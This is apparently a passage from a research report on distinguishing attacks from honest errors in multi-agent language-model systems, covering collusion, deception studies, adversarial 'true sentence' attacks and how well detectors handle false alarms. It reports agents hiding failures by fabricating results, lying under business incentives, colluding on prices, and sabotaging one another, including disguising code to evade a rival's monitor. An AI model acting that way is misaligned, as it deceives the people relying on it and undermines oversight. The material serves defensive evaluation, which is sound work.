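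Manipulators also have a reason to target influential agents, who will spread a claim further. Such targeting is a useful sign only where agents choose whom to contact, because in a group with a coordinator, every agent sends it results by design. Suppose honest agents send 30 percent of their optional messages to the coordinator, and a suspect sends nine out of ten. Chance alone would produce a share that high about once in 7,000 times, although an agent with urgent news might do the same. Xie and colleagues placed their malicious agent at random, so their results don't show how often attackers would target influential agents.

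### Coordination between sources

A claim is more convincing when several sources make it, so attackers have a reason to coordinate. But honest models can also agree on a false claim because they make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that when two closely related Llama models both answered a four-option question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 97 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. If coordinated attackers always give the same wrong answer, a match between two wrong answers is 3 times as likely from them as from random guessing, but only 1.03 times as likely as from these two models.

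Agents may also coordinate without an attacker. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. They also matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list when they couldn't communicate directly.

In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel during cooperative tasks. Most of the 19 models tested showed some tendency to collude without being told to. In other tests, agents planned to collude but often did not act on the plan. An investigator therefore needs to check both what agents wrote and what they did.

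A lack of visible coordination is also weak evidence of innocence. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees in which some members had secret instructions to steer the vote. In 57 percent of attempts, none of the colluders argued for their option in public before the vote. Even a monitor with access to every member's public position in every round detected only 5 percent of attempts when its false alarm rate was 1 percent.

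### Errors that favour one outcome

If a source's errors all help the same side, someone may have chosen them, but honest errors can also lean one way. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), three language models forecast the answers to 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) suggests a way to allow for this. By rough estimates, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9 in three of the four datasets. Subtracting the average answer for each question almost eliminated the correlation. An investigator could similarly measure how clean copies of a source usually err on each question, subtract that error, and check whether the source's remaining errors favour one side.

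The adjustment can greatly change the likelihood ratio. Suppose a manipulator's errors would always favour one side, and a source makes ten errors that all favour that side. If honest errors are independent and equally likely to favour either side, the ratio is 1,024 to 1 in favour of manipulation. If clean copies favour that side in 90 percent of their errors, the ratio is only 2.9 to 1.

### Reasoning that contradicts the message

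A mistaken agent believes what it says, so private reasoning that contains the right answer seems to be especially strong evidence of manipulation. *DecepEval* (2026) defines deception as goal-directed behaviour in which an agent misrepresents the situation, and gives the example of an agent that reports a successful download after its tool's output showed that the file does not exist.

But a mismatch does not always involve an intention to deceive. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models had to combine conflicting sources, some with fabricated statistics. Even when a model noted in its reasoning that a statistic was fabricated, it still endorsed the source. Such a model fails to act on its doubts, but its record would look much like that of a deceptive model.

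An agent may deceive even when there is no attacker. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested agents built on 11 models in situations where they could not complete a task properly. The agents typically hid the failure, for instance by guessing a result or fabricating a file.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes a method for separating lies from ignorance. The researchers asked a model a neutral question, such as whether a customer was entitled to a refund. If it answered correctly, they had it act as a customer-service agent with a business reason to refuse the refund, and counted its false statements. In a separate condition, they told it to lie.

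Across 18 models, agents lied in about 24 percent of cases with only an ordinary business incentive and 69 percent with a deceptive instruction. A proven lie is therefore less than three times as likely with the instruction as with the incentive alone. The ratio varies by model. When customers started with little trust in the agent, it was about 9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

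In the Larch case, the investigator could show a clean copy of the planner the same table and ask which version the project requires. The investigator should also have clean copies repeat the full task, because answering one question is easier than planning a whole program. If the clean copies write Larch 2 in 2 percent of runs, and a compromised planner always would, the planner's claim has a likelihood ratio of 50 in favor of compromise. If they write it in half the runs, the ratio is 2.

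An agent's actions can also contradict its messages. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four agents could catch a stag only if they all hunted it, but any agent could catch a hare alone. A hostile agent promised to hunt the stag and then hunted a hare, which left the others with nothing. In the next round, an honest agent running on Mixtral noticed the broken promise and reasoned that hunting the stag was now too risky, although it too had just signalled its commitment. An observer who saw only that round could easily mistake its caution for betrayal.

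### The correction test

In a more active approach, the investigator corrects the claim and watches what happens. This requires strong evidence that the agents can check and that did not come from the source, such as the results of installing and testing both versions of Larch. After recording every agent's answer, the investigator gives the evidence to the group and lets the discussion continue. The investigator then records whether the group recovers and whether the source withdraws its claim, repeats it or finds a new argument for the same conclusion.

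The investigator should give the same correction to some clean copies of the group and a false one to others. Without the false correction, the investigator cannot tell an agent that weighs evidence from one that accepts any correction.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, made this comparison with seven models. They challenged each model on questions it had consistently answered correctly and on others it had consistently got wrong. They used the same kinds of pressure in both cases, including repetition, claimed expertise and citations.

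To separate good judgment from a general willingness to give in, they used a measure of sensitivity from signal detection theory. If *H* is the rate at which a model gives in when the challenger is right, and *F* the rate when the challenger is wrong, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

where *z* converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve. A model that gives in to 80 percent of correct challenges and 20 percent of incorrect ones has a *d*′ of about 1.7. A model that gives in equally often to both has a *d*′ of zero.

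| Model | Gave up a right answer under pressure | Sensitivity, *d*′ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro | At most 25% | 1.5 to 1.8 |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | 53 to 81% | Below 0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55 to 97% | Below 0.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96 to 100% | Too close to the ceiling to estimate |

If the source runs on Llama 3.3 70B, withdrawing its claim shows very little, since that model gave in to nearly every challenge. A refusal to withdraw would be more informative, but how much more depends on the agent's instructions. When Basta and colleagues told the model to change an answer only if the change survived a fresh check or rested on evidence, its rate of giving in to a correct challenger who claimed expertise fell from 99 to 38 percent. If a manipulator always refuses, it would be 100 times as likely to refuse as a mistaken source without the instruction, but only 1.6 times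 as likely with it.

These challengers gave no reasons and cited textbooks that the agents could not look up. The models did better when they had something reliable to check. In a customer-service test, a system message stated whether a user's identity had passed verification. Five of the seven models never changed an account without that confirmation, and those five acted on at least 98 percent of verified requests. A correction test should therefore use evidence that agents can check, not just an assertion from someone in authority.

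A group's failure to recover is weak evidence of an attack, since even the honest groups in the song experiment rarely corrected themselves. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that majority pressure suppressed agents' independent corrections. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents that kept a correct answer through the first round of debate were less able to resist disagreement after the second.

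A manipulator can also pass the test by conceding and trying again later, so one cooperative response does little to clear a suspect. *Detection of adversarial intent in Human-AI teams using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026) used records of a trivia game in which an AI assistant helped three people for ten rounds and then worked against them for fifteen. Other language models judged the assistant's behaviour without seeing the questions or answers. When they saw one round at a time, the models without special training called every round harmless. With ten rounds together, GPT-4.1 and o3 were right 81 to 82 percent of the time, but GPT-4o did no better than chance.

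### Finding an unreliable scout

Anthropic tested whether models can detect a liar when nobody warns them that one is present. In each run, a listener made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on reports from four scripted scouts, each covering part of the situation. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

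The researchers compared the models with a simple rule that averages all reports and another that ignores a scout once two others have contradicted it. On the route decisions, Claude Mythos 5 stayed at about 85 percent accuracy as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell as low as 62 percent. Newer models generally came closer to the best possible score.

The experiment tests whether a listener stops relying on a bad source, but not whether it recognises a lie. If a scout with a faulty sensor made the same false reports as a lying scout, the listener would have the same evidence, so it should discount both equally and be just as accurate. A rule based on contradictions could also blame the wrong scout if two honest scouts shared an error.

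A different version of the experiment could test whether the listener can tell lying from error. Suppose a scout makes 20 claims, five of which matter to the decision, and exactly those five are false. If five errors fell at random among the 20 claims, they would land on those five about once in 15,500 times. However, an honest scout could still produce this pattern if its faulty sensor covered only the important facts. The experiment would therefore need an honest but unreliable scout for comparison, and the listener would have to say which it suspected.

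In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models advice from either a helpful or a malicious adviser. Malicious advice lowered the models' success rate by about 41 percentage points on average, even though the models could usually tell good advice from bad when asked to rate it. This test also had no honestly mistaken adviser, so it cannot show whether the models distinguish malice from incompetence.

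### Agents that mistook one another for saboteurs

Agents can also see malice where there is none. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite a program, each in a different programming language. None knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the copies replaced each other's work and quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose.

The agents then began sabotaging one another. They disabled accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's. One agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program identify itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring software would not interfere with it. By then, the agents were showing several of the signs of a manipulator, including persistence and deception, although no outsider had attacked the system.

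Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model. With Mythos 5, 98 percent ended in a truce, although in some of these one agent had first locked the others out. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes ended by force or never settled. Agents that reached a truce often recognised that the others had conflicting instructions, apologised and asked for a human to step in.

There is good evidence that agents can over-attribute malice when someone repeatedly undoes their work, but it does not show that they are suspicious in general. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, asked models why a doctor had reported a colleague's fraud. Four recent Claude models, including Fable 5.1, rated an intention to harm the colleague lower than people did. In a similar story about an office worker, Gemma 4 12B suggested a hostile motive in at most 1 percent of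 its answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 percent for people. When the story mentioned a grudge, the model suggested one in 55 to 93 percent of its answers.

Agents' judgments about motive therefore seem to depend heavily on whether the situation gives a reason for hostility. An investigator should treat one agent's accusation against another as a lead to check, and find out what instructions both agents had. Making every agent more suspicious can also make it harder for honest agents to agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, the warning about possible hostile agents lowered the rate of valid agreement in honest Qwen3-14B groups from 75.4 to 59.1 percent.

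### Misleading with a true sentence

The propagandist described earlier misled people using only genuine results. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (October 2026) reports that a single true sentence often misled a language model that still had all the original evidence.

The attack adds a sentence that weakens the link between the evidence and the right conclusion. In one example, a program had a flaw that let outsiders insert web code. The attack added the true but irrelevant fact that a different operation in the program stayed within its memory limits. The model then changed its verdict from vulnerable to safe, with 98 percent confidence.

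The researchers tested 18 models on medical questions and software security. With up to ten attempts per question, the attack overturned an average of 55 percent of correct answers from proprietary models and 80 percent from open-weight models. In a smaller test, sentences that qualified an important point succeeded 22 percentage points more often than sentences that qualified an unimportant one, and 26.5 points more often than neutral restatements of the evidence.

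Checking the added sentences against the original evidence did little to stop the attacks. Among successful attacks on GPT-5.6 Luna, 83 percent of the medical sentences and 91 percent of the security sentences both passed the same model's check and went undetected when it tried to identify the added text.

The medical debates described earlier showed that debate made the answers worse. Across the medical and security questions, 23.7 percent of the teams that had been right became wrong, while only 4.7 percent of those that had been wrong became right. This raised the error rate from 50.0 to 59.5 percent. The researchers set the starting rate, so these figures do not measure how often such an attack would succeed in ordinary use. All three agents in each team had read the same misleading sentence, so the discussion gave them no new evidence against it.

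An investigator cannot tell whether a source is mistaken or manipulating just by checking whether its statement is true. An honest reviewer might add the same accurate but irrelevant note about memory, and the planner in the honest Larch run wrote something false. Removing a sentence and rerunning the group can show whether the sentence changed the answer. To learn why it was there, the investigator has to look at who added it and what else they could have reported.

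### Weighing the signs in the Larch case

The table applies these signs to the Larch planner, using probabilities invented for illustration. An investigator would estimate the error column from clean runs and the attack column from attacked runs. The investigator should not simply multiply the ratios, because one cause can produce several signs. For example, an honest instruction to defend the original plan could make the planner both ignore a correction and hide its doubts. The table also leaves out an agent that misbehaves on its own, which could show many of the same signs as an attacker.

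| Observation | Probability under attack | Probability under honest error | Likelihood ratio | Favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner repeats "Larch 2" after seeing test results that rule it out | 60% | 5% | 12 | Attack |
| It tells the coder Larch 2 and the reviewer Larch 3, having read nothing new in between | 20% | 4% | 5 | Attack |
| Its private notes say Larch 3 | 50% | 10% | 5 | Attack |
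| It also copied harmless details from the Larch 2 row, such as the release date | 10% | 70% | 1/7 | Error |
| It corrects the version before anyone objects | 2% | 20% | 1/10 | Error |
| Its other mistakes include some that would make the program safer | 15% | 60% | 1/4 | Error |
| It sends the claim to the coder, as the pipeline requires | 100% | 100% | 1 | Neither |
| It sounds certain | 90% | 90% | 1 | Neither |
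| The coder and the reviewer repeat the claim | 95% | 95% | 1 | Neither |
| The coder and the reviewer keep using Larch 2 after the correction | 40% | 40% | 1 | Neither |
| Every other statement in its message is true | 80% | 80% | 1 | Neither |

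## How much an automated alarm proves

An investigator can weigh signs like these in a few suspicious runs, but a large system may complete thousands of runs a day. Its operators may rely on a detector, software that reads the agents' messages and raises an alarm when an agent appears to be compromised. How much an alarm proves depends on how often the detector raises one when there is no attack. Error cascades among honest agents are the hardest case, because their messages look most like those of a group under attack.

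### How INFA-GUARD looks for attackers

INFA-GUARD, Zhou and colleagues' defence, scores agents separately as attackers and as misled agents. It treats the group as a graph, with agents as nodes and message channels as links. An embedding model converts each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each agent, the software combines the list for the latest reply, the change since the previous reply, and the average of all replies so far. The change helps tell the two kinds of agent apart because a misled agent switches position partway through a discussion, while an attacker would normally push the same answer from the start.

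A graph neural network, which combines each agent's data with its neighbours' data, then estimates the probability that each agent is an attacker and the probability that it is misled. Zhou and colleagues trained the network on simulated attacks, so they knew which agents were attackers and which were misled.

During training, the network receives a penalty if an agent looks misled but all its neighbours look innocent. Let *m* be the agent's misled score, and let *A* and *M* be the highest attacker score and the highest misled score among its neighbours. The penalty is

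*m* (1 − *A*)² (1 − *M*)².

If an agent has a misled score of 0.8 and its neighbours' misled and attacker scores are all 0.1, the penalty is 0.52. If one neighbour's attacker score rises to 0.9, the penalty drops below 0.01. Training therefore discourages the network from giving an agent a high misled score unless it is near an attacker or another misled agent.

After scoring the agents, the software replaces each suspected attacker with a copy of the agent that has the lowest attacker score. It also has a language model rewrite the replies of agents that seem misled. For groups with random connections, the table gives the percentage of agents that misbehaved or gave a wrong answer after three rounds.

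| Attack | GPT-4o-mini, no defence | GPT-4o-mini, INFA-GUARD | Qwen3-235B-A22B, no defence | Qwen3-235B-A22B, INFA-GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading instructions, common-sense questions | 59.3% | 23.3% | 79.3% | 13.4% |
| Misleading instructions, general knowledge | 41.0% | 15.0% | 58.3% | 20.0% |
| Misleading instructions, school arithmetic | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.0% | 3.3% |
| Tools | 67.5% | 2.1% | 14.3% | 3.7% |
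| Memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 44.0% | 8.7% |

INFA-GUARD matched or beat six other defences in nine of these ten tests. The results are good evidence that it improves answers under attack, but they do not show how often it accuses the right agent. GPT-4o, a stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, rewrites suspect replies and is told to give the correct answer, so some of the improvement may come from a better model answering the question.

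### Misled agents without an attacker

Zhou and colleagues' definition of a misled agent can also fit agents in groups that nobody has attacked. On ordinary questions, it formally requires only that an agent outside the attacker's control starts with a correct answer and later has a wrong one. Some agents did this in the honest Llama-3.1-70B groups that Nilayam and colleagues tested.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that every misled agent is connected to an attacker through a chain of other misled agents, assuming that an agent cannot go wrong if all its neighbours are sound. But real agents sometimes abandon a right answer through their own reasoning, and in an honest cascade the chain leads back to an agent that made a mistake.

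The training penalty is less strict than the proof, because a misled neighbour satisfies it almost as well as an attacker. If two neighbouring agents both have misled scores of 0.8 and no agent has an attacker score above 0.1, the penalty for each is only 0.03. So the network could label an honest cascade fairly accurately, as a cluster of misled agents with no attacker.

However, a later step can still produce an accusation. The software keeps a running average of each agent's misled score, giving the newest score a weight of 0.3. If the average rises by 0.05 or more in one round, which takes a new score about 0.17 above the old average, the software looks for a neighbour to blame. It compares the highest attacker score among the neighbours with their highest misled score, and labels the neighbour with the higher of the two.

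This rule has no minimum score. Suppose an honest agent changes its mind, and its misled score rises from an average of 0.1 to 0.4. Among its neighbours, the highest attacker score is 0.2 and the highest misled score is 0.15. The software would label the neighbour with the score of 0.2 an attacker, despite estimating an 80 percent chance that this agent is innocent. The replacement would also lack the accused agent's role, memory and tools. In a hidden-profile problem, the group would lose any facts that only that agent had.

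Zhou and colleagues do not report how often INFA-GUARD accuses an agent in a clean run, whether the run ends in a right or wrong answer. Such accusations could be rare if the network gives honest agents very low scores, but their experiments do not test this.

### How other detectors label honest errors

*PropGuard* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to recognising honest errors, because its detector has written criteria for when an agent is not compromised. It treats each agent in each round as a separate item. One model gives every item a risk score, a second explores outwards from the three highest-scoring items, and a third judges the items the second has collected.

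According to the criteria, an agent is compromised if it follows passages in its memory that other agents lack, follows corrupted tool output, adopts a position from a compromised neighbour, or tries to manipulate others, which includes asserting an answer without evidence. An agent is not compromised if it shows real uncertainty or discusses several views without pushing a wrong answer, or if its memory contains only the task and its reply reflects independent reasoning.

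An agent that makes a mistake on its own should pass this test, but honest agents in a cascade may not. The Larch planner is the only agent that reads the documentation, so it follows text that the others lack. If the third model takes this as a sign of poisoning, it could also judge the coder compromised for believing the planner. An honest agent that copies another honest agent's mistake fits neither list, since its neighbour is not compromised and its own reasoning is not independent.

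PropGuard also investigates every run, because it always starts from the three highest scores, however low they are. It then traces the items judged harmful back to the earliest ones and treats those as the source. If the third model wrongly judges even one item harmful in a clean run, PropGuard will find a "source".

The risk scores can be misleading, as one of Yan and colleagues' own examples shows. Eight agents discussed whether light fixtures are a fixed asset, and three of them had false passages in their memories. By the last round, the attackers scored between 0.82 and 0.84, while four of the five honest agents scored between 0.97 and 1.00. The honest agent with the highest score had given the right answer throughout. PropGuard found all three attackers by examining the full records, but it also flagged an honest agent as a fourth source, based on a round in which that agent had answered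 correctly.

Yan and colleagues tested how well PropGuard finds the sources of attacks and how much it improves the group's answers. They do not report how often it raises false alarms on clean runs.

Other detectors deliberately group honest errors with attacks. In *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems*, Gosmar and Dahl (2026) describe agents that monitor a shared conversation and report to a coordinator. They tested a prototype on 500 attack messages and 500 benign ones. The attacks included 100 messages categorized as hallucination: 40 factually wrong statements, 30 unsupported statements, and 30 prompts that try to make an agent invent something.

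With Gemma 4 12B as the monitor, the prototype detected 83.8 percent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 11.4 percent of the benign messages. But the test counts flagging an honest agent's false statement as a success, so the false alarm rate excludes alarms triggered by honest errors.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how often the prototype would flag honest errors. The monitor detected 68 of the 100 hallucination messages, which consisted of 30 prompts and 70 wrong or unsupported statements. Even if it detected all 30 prompts, it must have flagged at least 38 of the statements, and it may have flagged 68. If honest agents had written those 70 statements, the monitor's false alarm rate on honest errors would be between 54 and 97 percent. These are single messages rather than whole runs, but they suggest that a detector's false alarm rate can be far higher on honest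 errors than on ordinary benign messages.

Combining attackers and honest agents that make errors into one category is reasonable if the aim is to stop false information from spreading. *BRA-Audit* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) chooses which agents' outputs to check when there is not enough money to check them all. It calls any agent that produces corrupted information "malicious", including one that hallucinates or receives a tool error, and explains that the term does not imply intent. But when the categories are combined, better group performance is not evidence that a defence can recognise attackers. In the paper's tests, clean groups scored 0.816 overall with no checking, while attacked groups scored 0.836 with one existing defence and 0.866 with another, so the checking must have corrected some honest errors as well.

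AgentXposed, which Xie and colleagues introduced in *Who's the Mole?*, does try to detect hidden intentions. A language model scores each agent from 1 to 10 on six personality traits, including honesty, and updates the scores during the discussion. If they change by more than one point on average, the software asks the agents follow-up questions based on a police interrogation method. Between 75 and 84 percent of the agents it flagged for intention-hiding attacks were malicious, depending on the attack and the group's layout. It detected 56 to 78 percent of the malicious agents.

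Each of these test logs contained a malicious agent, so the results do not show how often a detector would falsely accuse an agent in a clean run, where none is malicious. Xie and colleagues' clean groups got 15 to 24 percent of questions wrong on the same test of general knowledge. Those runs would have supplied the missing cases, but the paper reports no detector results for them.

| Detector | How it treats an honest error | False alarms reported | False alarm rate on clean runs that ended wrong |
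|---|---|---|---|
| INFA-GUARD | As a misled agent, if the agent was right at first | None for clean runs | Missing |
| PropGuard | As harmless, if the agent's memory is clean and its reasoning independent | None for clean runs | Missing |
| Sentinel Agents | As an attack | 11.4% of benign messages | Missing, because false statements count as attacks |
| AgentXposed | No separate category | 16 to 25% of accusations in attacked runs | Missing |

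Averaging results can hide how many alarms came from groups without attackers. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) describes tests in which the share of compromised agents ranged from 0 to 40 percent, but by default it reports averages across these groups, not separate results for those with no compromised agents.

### A test set with four cells

To find out what an alarm means, an evaluator needs the alarm rate for clean runs that ended correctly, clean runs that ended incorrectly, attacked runs that ended correctly and attacked runs that ended incorrectly. The table gives invented rates for two detectors, one that responds to errors whatever their cause and one that responds to attacks.

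| Type of run | Alarm rate of the error detector | Alarm rate of the attack detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, ended right | 1% | 1% |
| Clean, ended wrong | 90% | 5% |
| Attacked, ended right | 1% | 90% |
| Attacked, ended wrong | 90% | 90% |

When a run has ended wrong, an alarm from the error detector is no evidence of an attack, because the alarm is equally likely with or without one. An evaluator who compares only successful attacks with clean runs that ended correctly can't tell the two detectors apart, since both catch 90 percent of the attacks and have a 1 percent false alarm rate. The error detector may still be useful for finding mistakes.

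The clean runs that ended in a wrong answer should contain mistakes the agents made themselves. Xu and Gao found that errors researchers insert can have recognisable wording, so a detector might treat them differently from natural ones. The attacks should also promote the same wrong answers that honest groups tend to reach. Otherwise, the detector could do well just by learning which answers attackers prefer.

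Dividing the honest failures by cause also helps. A detector that flags agents for changing their answers might raise many false alarms on cascades but few on shared errors, where the agents are wrong from the start. If the evaluator combines the two, the false alarm rate will depend on the proportion of each in the test.

Measuring how often an alarm goes off on clean runs that end wrong can take many runs. If 15 percent of clean runs end wrong, 100 clean runs supply only about 15 examples. If three of those 15 set off an alarm, the estimated false alarm rate is 20 percent, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent. Measuring a rate of 20 percent to within 5 percentage points takes about 250 such runs, or roughly 1,700 clean runs in total.

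Operators should run this test on their own system, because a detector's results can vary considerably between set-ups. When Yan and colleagues tested INFA-GUARD against tool attacks, 17.7 percent of agents still misbehaved, compared with 2.1 percent in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Both used GPT-4o-mini agents with random connections and the same source of attacks. The agents also behaved differently in the two studies when they had no defence, so the attacks or the agents' instructions may have differed in practice.

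### From an alarm to a probability

Even with all four alarm rates, an investigator needs the base rate, which is the share of all runs that are attacked. In an invented example, 50 of 10,000 runs are attacked, and the detector catches 45 of them. Fifteen percent of the clean runs end wrong. The detector falsely flags 20 percent of those and 1 percent of the clean runs that end right.

| Type of run | Number of runs | Alarm rate | Number of alarms |
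|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 50 | 90% | 45 |
| Clean, ended right | 8,458 | 1% | 85 |
| Clean, ended wrong | 1,492 | 20% | 298 |
| Total | 10,000 | | 428 |

Only 45 of the 428 alarms, or about 10.5 percent, are real. An evaluator who measured false alarms only on runs that ended right, and assumed that the 1 percent rate held for all clean runs, would estimate about 100 false alarms and conclude that 31 percent of alarms were real. If the false alarm rate on clean runs that ended wrong were 50 percent, the true figure would be about 5 percent.

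The alarm is still useful. By checking the 428 flagged runs, the operators would find 45 of the 50 attacks, whereas checking 428 runs at random would find about two. But someone who treated every alarm as proof of an attack would be wrong nearly nine times out of ten.

Security researchers studied this problem long before language model agents existed. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a computer system that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. If a detector flags all 20 and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, only 66 percent of its alarms are real. If it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, the figure falls to about 2 percent.

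How much an alarm proves depends much less on how many intrusions the detector misses than on how often it raises false alarms. In Axelsson's example, lowering the detection rate from 100 to 70 percent reduces the share of alarms that are real only from 66 to 58 percent. Axelsson concluded that false alarms are the limiting factor for such detectors. Beznosov's lecture slides, *Intrusion Detection* (2012), repeat Axelsson's advice to judge the false alarm rate against the number of intrusions one expects to detect.

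In Gosmar and Dahl's test of detectors, half the messages were attacks, and 88 percent of Gemma 4 12B's alarms were correct. If only one message in 200 were an attack, 3.6 percent of its alarms would be correct at the same detection and false alarm rates. Qwen3 8B missed more than half the attacks, but it raised false alarms on only 2.2 percent of benign messages. If one message in 200 were an attack, 9 percent of its alarms would be correct.

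The base rate matters just as much when an investigator reasons from a wrong answer instead of an alarm. In the herding example, 15.5 percent of honest groups ended in a wrong herd, compared with 40.9 percent of groups whose first agent was compromised. If 1 percent of 10,000 groups contained such an agent, about 41 of the 100 attacked groups and 1,535 of the 9,900 honest ones would end in a wrong herd. A wrong herd therefore raises the probability of an attack from 1 percent to only about 2.6 percent. Also learning that the first agent had announced the wrong answer would raise it to 3.3 percent.

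### Several alarms from one cascade

Investigators can combine evidence by working with odds. If two pieces of evidence are independent,

odds after the evidence = odds before × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio.

Here, two pieces of evidence are independent if, once we know whether there was an attack, seeing one does not change the probability of the other. In the invented example, the odds of an attack start at 50 to 9,950, or 1 to 199. The detector catches 90 percent of attacks and raises an alarm on 3.85 percent of all clean runs, so an alarm has a likelihood ratio of about 23. Multiplying the starting odds by this ratio gives odds of about 0.12 to 1, which is the same 10.5 percent probability as before.

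The ratio is different if the investigator already knows how the run ended. Suppose the detector catches 90 percent of attacks, whether or not they succeed. If the run ended correctly, an alarm has a ratio of 90, because only 1 percent of clean runs that end correctly set it off. If the run ended wrong, the ratio is only 4.5, because 20 percent of clean runs that end wrong set it off. Investigators mostly look at runs that ended wrong, where an alarm is much weaker evidence.

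Signs from a single cascade are usually not independent. Suppose the detector flags both the coder and the reviewer in the Larch pipeline. If each alarm had a likelihood ratio of 23 and the two were independent, the probability of an attack would rise to 73 percent. But the reviewer repeats the coder's claim whether or not there is an attack, so the first alarm may make the second almost certain. In that case, the second alarm adds no evidence and the probability stays at 10.5 percent.

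Separate mistakes can also have a common cause. In the herding example, with a base rate of 1 percent, the first agent's five wrong answers would mean an 81 percent probability of an attack if honest errors were independent, but only 3.3 percent if a single misunderstanding could cause all five.

Using two different kinds of detector does not guarantee independence either. Gosmar and Dahl combined the Gemma 4 monitor with simple rules that look for suspicious phrases. On its own, an alarm from the monitor had a likelihood ratio of 7.4, and an alarm from the rules had one of 2.6. If the two were independent, an alarm from both would have a ratio of 19. But 130 attacks and 23 benign messages triggered both, which gives a ratio of only 5.7. An alarm from both was therefore no stronger evidence of an attack than an alarm from the monitor alone. Benign messages that triggered the rules were much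 more likely than other benign messages to trigger the monitor, perhaps because many of them quoted real attacks.

Evidence from outside the cascade is more likely to add information. For example, the investigator might find that someone changed the planner's instructions shortly before the run and cannot explain why. Suppose such a change precedes 60 percent of attacks and 1 percent of clean runs that set off an alarm. The likelihood ratio is then 60, and finding the change would raise the probability of an attack from 10.5 to 88 percent.

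An administrator's careless edit could cause an honest mistake that sets off the alarm. If 10 percent of false alarms follow an unexplained change, the ratio falls to 6 and the probability to 41 percent. The investigator should therefore measure how often unexplained changes occur in clean runs that set off the alarm.

### When to answer "undetermined"

Investigators should be able to give three answers: attack, honest error, or undetermined. One way to do this is to set two thresholds for the probability of an attack before looking at the evidence. For instance, they might report an attack if the probability is above 95 percent, an honest error if it is below 1 percent, and "undetermined" in between. The right thresholds depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

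With the invented figures, an alarm alone gives a 10.5 percent probability of an attack, so the answer is "undetermined". To raise that probability to 95 percent, the investigator would need further independent evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 160 in favour of an attack. To lower it below 1 percent, the evidence would have to favour an honest error by a ratio of about 12.

Uncertainty about the base rate can also make the answer "undetermined". Operators rarely know how often attackers target their system, partly because they have not detected every attack. If the base rate in the example were 0.05 percent instead of 0.5 percent, an alarm would mean a 1.2 percent chance of an attack. If it were 5 percent, the chance would be 55 percent. An investigator should calculate this chance across the plausible range of base rates and give a definite answer only if every value leads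 to the same conclusion.

When a run ends with a wrong result, an alarm from INFA-GUARD, PropGuard, Sentinel Agents or AgentXposed is a reason to investigate, but operators cannot tell from it whether there was an attack until they measure the missing false alarm rates themselves.

"Undetermined" can be a temporary answer. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly when attackers are rare, while ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes building a waiting time into the response. For a group of agents, waiting helps only if it brings new evidence from outside the cascade, such as the edit history of the page the planner read.

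## Judging real incidents from incomplete records

In an experiment, researchers know the right answer and which agents they compromised, keep every message, and can run the group again. An investigator of a deployed system may have none of these advantages. Users and other software keep changing the system, so a rerun starts from different conditions. The operator may also have withdrawn the model. The logs may lack important steps, and nobody has a list of the attackers. In 2026, investigators faced some or all of these problems when they studied a social network for AI agents, a break-in by OpenAI's models, and hundreds of user reports of suspicious behaviour.

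### Posting times on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site reserved for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. It had a flaw that let people post as any agent, and about 17,000 human accounts controlled its 1.5 million registered agents. Within days of the opening, the agents seemed to have founded a religion, claimed consciousness and declared humanity obsolete. Some observers took this as a sign of what agents do when left alone, but people may have written or directed some of the posts.

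Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to tell from posting times which agents people were steering. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at set intervals of four hours or more to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, so Li reasoned that human steering would make the gaps between posts irregular. The measure is the coefficient of variation,

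CV = (standard deviation of the gaps) / (average gap).

Gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours between posts give a coefficient of variation (CV) of about 0.2. Li collected 226,938 posts over 14 days and classified the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. The other 82 percent of agents had posted too little to classify.

| CV | Li's interpretation | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Autonomous | 584 | 5.9% |
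| 0.3 to 0.5 | Autonomous | 926 | 9.4% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| 1 to 2 | Human-influenced | 3,722 | 37.8% |
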